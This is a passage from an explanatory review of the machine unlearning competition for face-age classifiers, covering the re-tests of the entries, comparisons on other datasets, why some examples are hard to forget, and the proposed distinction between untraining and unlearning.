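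Ahn and colleagues also published the best evidence on the value of randomness. Resetting random layers scored 0.0617, compared with 0.0496 for fine-tuning alone. When they chose the layers by Fisher information, a measure of how much the outputs depend on each weight, the score fell to 0.0486. They think this happened because the method chose the same layers in every run, so the 512 models varied too little. Part of the benefit of random resets may therefore come from the contest's use of a single original model. Repeating the cycle helped more, raising the score from 0.0680 to 0.0844, but resetting twice as much in a single cycle lowered it slightly.

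### Choices fitted to the contest

Seif's class weights are the clearest example of a step designed for this dataset. They assume ten age groups and depend on how common each is in CASIA-SURF, so the organisers had to remove them before trying the entry on other data. Other settings, such as Kookmin's 30% and the amounts of noise, could in principle work elsewhere, but the teams chose them for one network and one kind of photograph. Oleszko tuned his entry on public leaderboard scores and called such tuning very important.

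The teams had little other information to work with. toshi_k complained that the organisers had not revealed how they trained the original model, and that using the class weights they supplied lowered his score. The teams also disagreed about which layers to reset. Amnesiacs and Sun deliberately reset the last layer, while Ahn and colleagues raised their score from 0.0856 to 0.0926 by not resetting it.

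Some of the tuning probably did not carry over even to the second split of the same photographs. Ahn and colleagues report an average score of about 0.094 for each version of their algorithm and a best score of 0.1024. But Forget finished below toshi_k and marvelworld, so its private score cannot have been higher than the 0.0785 those two received. The higher figures presumably come from the public leaderboard. Each half of the fifth-place entry scored only about 0.07 there on its own.

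## Did the leading entries beat existing methods, and have the findings held up?

Several of the leading entries beat published methods when the organisers re-tested them in 2024 using the competition's measure. On other data, some entries kept their lead, but the winning entry often did not. A later comparison using simpler measures ranked ordinary fine-tuning near the top.

### The 2024 re-test

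Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues tested seven of the top eight entries against the Finetune baseline and five published methods. Of the published methods, SCRUB pushes a copy of the model away from the original's outputs on the forget set. NegGrad+, from the same team, raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Random Label trains the model on random labels for the forget set and then on the retain set. SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. L1-sparse fine-tunes the model with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

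The organisers kept the face photographs and the ResNet-18 classifier but split the photographs into new retain and forget sets. They doubled each group to 1,024 models and trained a separate original model for every unlearning run. They repeated the comparison ten times with fresh models, for a total of about 20,000 full training runs. This let them measure how much each score varied by chance, which they could not do in the contest because they scored each entry only once.

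Several entries had both a higher forgetting quality (F) and a higher final score than the published methods. Sebastian had the highest F, followed by Forget, which had finished only eighth in the contest. But the adjustment for accuracy lowered Sebastian's score more than any other, which is unsurprising for a method that replaces 99% of the weights. SCRUB had high accuracy on the retain and test data but a low F.

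The organisers acknowledged that this comparison favoured the entries. The entrants had spent weeks improving their scores on this measure, while the published methods may have been meant for uses that another measure suits better. In a talk later that year, *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?*, Eleni Triantafillou (2024) asked whether we should expect an algorithm developed for one metric to work well on another.

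To make the comparison fairer, the organisers tuned the published methods generously. For most of them, they tried all 27 combinations of three values for each of three settings and kept the one with the best final score. Few users could tune a method this thoroughly. Even so, tuning only adjusts a method's settings, whereas the entrants had designed their whole methods around the score. The settings the organisers list for SCRUB also omit its optional rewinding step, which was added for privacy, so they may have tested SCRUB without it.

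### Checks on the scoring

The re-test showed that the contest had underrated its winner, Fanchuan, by starting every run from a single original model. This put Fanchuan at a disadvantage because it adds no random noise of its own.

The ranking was stable under the setups that needed more compute. In one, the organisers trained 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models once and reused them in every repeat. In another, they drew repeatedly from a pool of 8,192 models of each kind, which took less than half the training of 20 repeats with all new models. Both gave values of F similar to those from the full method.

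The organisers also checked how much chance had inflated the measured strength of the best attack on each photograph. When they chose the attacks using one set of models and measured them on another, F rose somewhat but the ranking did not change.

Many earlier papers had used a much simpler measure, the accuracy gap, which is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. This was a poor guide to F. Several methods with similar gaps had very different F values, although the Finetune baseline did badly on both measures, with a gap of 8 percentage points and the lowest F. A model can match the retrained models' accuracy while making mistakes on different photographs, or while being much more confident about the ones it gets right.

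The entries also ranked differently under a simple membership inference attack on individual models than they did under F. They again beat the Finetune baseline, but the results varied so much between models that the ranking may mean little.

The main practical problem with F is how much computation it requires. To check a single deletion this way, a company would have to train hundreds of models without the deleted data, and any one of those models would already fulfil the deletion request. The organisers suggested that a company could test an algorithm once and then rely on it for later requests, but this is only safe if the algorithm performs predictably on new forget sets and new data.

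### Results on other data

To see how well the methods worked on other data, the organisers tested them on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters. They took 30,400 images, the same number as in the face data, and trained a ResNet-18 to recognise 62 characters. The forget set was 467 images by writers who had no images in the retain set. The organisers ran each method first with its settings from the face data, then again after a small search for better settings.

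Only some of the entries still beat the published methods, and one of those methods, Random Label, did better than some entries. Sebastian was by far the best without new tuning, perhaps because it is simple. The organisers found no good settings for Fanchuan, although their search varied only its three learning rates. More extensive tuning could change the ranking, as they warned, but a company with a new dataset would have to do that tuning itself, and scoring each attempt with F would take a lot of computation.

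Seif had to run without its class weights, but this may not have mattered much. On the face data, removing them lowered its score only slightly, within the margin of error. Adding class weights to the repair phase helped Kookmin a little but made Fanchuan worse.

Cadet and colleagues ran a much broader test, comparing 18 methods on five image datasets. They used a ResNet-18 on all five and a small vision transformer on four, for nine pairings of dataset and model. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. The methods included the top seven entries, although only toshi_k's half of the fifth-place entry. They tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and ran the best one on ten original models. Each forget set was a random 10% of the training images.

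They used two main measures. The first, deviation, adds up the relative differences in accuracy between unlearned and retrained models on the retain, forget and test sets, so zero is a perfect match. The second is how well the unlearned models resisted a simple membership inference attack. For each combination, they sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups on each measure. The table shows how often each method was in the best group and, in the last column, its deviation on UTKFace, a set of faces in five age groups that is the closest of the five datasets to the competition's.

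| Method | Best group for deviation (of 9) | Best group for resisting attack (of 9) | Deviation on UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan (1st) | 6 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Kookmin (2nd) | 8 | 9 | 0.08 |
| Seif (3rd) | 7 | 7 | 0.02 |
| Sebastian (4th) | 7 | 6 | 0.17 |
| toshi_k's method (half of 5th) | 7 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Amnesiacs (6th) | 7 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Sun (7th) | 2 | 7 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 6 | 0.04 |
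| NegGrad+ | 5 | 5 | 0.18 |
| SCRUB | 4 | 5 | 0.29 |

Cadet and colleagues recommended two methods, Kookmin and toshi_k's. In tests on CIFAR-10, both also withstood a stronger attack adapted from LiRA. The team concluded that the competition's winning method was less reliable on other datasets and networks.

Fanchuan had the lowest deviation of any method, 0.04, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Kookmin's was 0.71, because its accuracy on the test images fell to 38%, compared with 55% for retrained models. Kookmin was consistently good, but in each of the nine combinations at least one other method did as well or better on both measures.

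Fine-tuning tied with Kookmin for first place on deviation, and on UTKFace it beat five of the seven entries. In the 2024 re-test, by contrast, the Finetune baseline had the lowest F. Cadet and colleagues tuned the method thoroughly, while the organisers ran their baseline for a single epoch with fixed settings. The two main measures Cadet and colleagues used also resemble the accuracy gap and the simple attack, neither of which had matched the ranking by F, so the disagreement may have as much to do with the measures as with the methods.

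### Why some examples are harder to forget

An average such as F can hide people whose photographs no method forgets. In the re-test, the organisers added up each photograph's ε across twelve methods. Some totals came close to the maximum of about 72, which means almost every method failed on those photographs about as badly as the test could detect. Other photographs were easy for all the methods. The choice of method also affects who stays exposed. The hardest photographs often differed between Sebastian and Forget, the two entries with the highest F, and Forget left very few photographs with an ε above 4.

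Peter Triantafillou's group was studying the causes at about the same time. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) identified two in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. Peter and Eleni Triantafillou were the paper's joint senior authors.

The first cause is memorisation. An example's memorisation score is

Pr[correct when the example is in the training data] − Pr[correct when it is not]

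If models classify an unusual picture correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.75. The researchers made forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores. Most algorithms did worse as scores rose. With low scores, the original model already behaved much like a retrained one, so even doing nothing worked well. Random Label and SalUn did better as scores rose. They made the model fail on pictures that a retrained model would still get right, which did the most damage when scores were low.

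The second cause is entanglement, which means that the model represents the forget set and the retain set similarly. The researchers measured it by dividing the spread within the two sets by the distance between their centres. Every algorithm did worse when entanglement was high, and the drop was largest for Random Label and SalUn. If the model represents two pictures similarly, training it on a wrong label for one will probably make it mislabel the other.

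For these comparisons, they used a simpler measure than F, called "tug of war" (ToW):

ToW = (1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

Each gap is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on that set. Gaps of 5, 2 and 3 percentage points give 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.90, and a perfect match gives 1. ToW takes far less compute than F, and most of the algorithms needed only three runs. But ToW's first term is based on the accuracy gap, which the competition paper found to be a poor guide to F. The five authors, four of whom also worked on the competition paper, partly made up for this by also reporting a membership inference attack.

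The researchers then used memorisation to improve existing methods. Their framework, RUM, divides the forget set into low-, medium- and high-memorisation parts and unlearns them in turn. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ToW of fine-tuning from 0.849 to 0.937. Dividing the forget set at random lowered the score to 0.712, so the gain did not come simply from working in smaller batches. The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the low-memorisation part alone, fine-tuning for the medium part and using SalUn for the high part. Exact memorisation scores require training many models, but an estimate based on the model's confidence needs less computation and gave similar gains.

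In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026), Zhao, Luca and Peter Triantafillou tested whether these results also apply to newer networks. They used three families of vision transformer (ViT, Swin and DINOv2) and four image datasets, and averaged most results over three runs. They measured ToW and a variant that replaces accuracy on the forget set with the result of a membership inference attack. On CIFAR-100, the original Swin-Tiny model had a ToW of 0.670 without any unlearning. NegGrad+ raised this to 0.851 on its own and to 0.975 when used within RUM.

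The choice of measure mattered here too. With RUM, SalUn scored 0.903 on ToW for the ViT-Small network but only 0.709 on the attack-based version. The methods also ranked differently than on older convolutional networks such as ResNet. Fine-tuning tended to suit ViT, while NegGrad+ suited Swin. NegGrad+ remained stable over up to ten successive deletion requests, which matters because a company would receive requests over time. The benchmark did not include SCRUB or any competition entry, so the best evidence on how the entries perform on transformers still comes from the small transformer that Cadet and colleagues tested.

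### Untraining and unlearning

Some of the disagreement over measures comes from researchers using "unlearning" for two different tasks. Eleni Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the field should separate them. They call removing the influence of specific examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, using the forget set as a sample of it.

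Suppose a classifier was trained on 5,000 pictures of cats, and the forget set contains 50 of them. After untraining, it should behave like a model trained on the other 4,950, and will probably still recognise cats well. After unlearning the concept, it should do no better on cats than a model that never trained on any. In the competition's notation, the target is A(D∖S) for untraining and A(D∖S_full) for unlearning, where S_full is every training example of the concept. The two tasks are the same only if the forget set contains all of those examples.

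The paper classes deleting users' data as untraining, so the competition's task was untraining too. Success in the competition is therefore little evidence that an entry could remove a dangerous skill or a harmful bias. The paper cites work by Goel and colleagues in which algorithms designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

Untraining and removing a concept need different tests. A membership inference attack suits untraining because it checks for traces of particular examples. When the goal is to remove a concept, the attack can find no trace of the forget set even though the model retains the concept from other examples. In November 2026, Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* reported that language models can do well on standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information they were supposed to forget, though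 the competition set a different task.

The paper also answers two objections. The first is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". The paper responds that nobody has defined these terms precisely, and that it is unclear whether they describe what the algorithm receives or what it achieves. The second objection is that each paper can state which problem it solves. The paper argues that shared terms would make it easier to compare results and choose suitable tests.

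Their definition of unlearning depends on S_full, and they acknowledge that in practice nobody may be able to list every training example of a concept. A company deleting a user's photographs doesn't have this problem if it has kept track of which ones it used for training.
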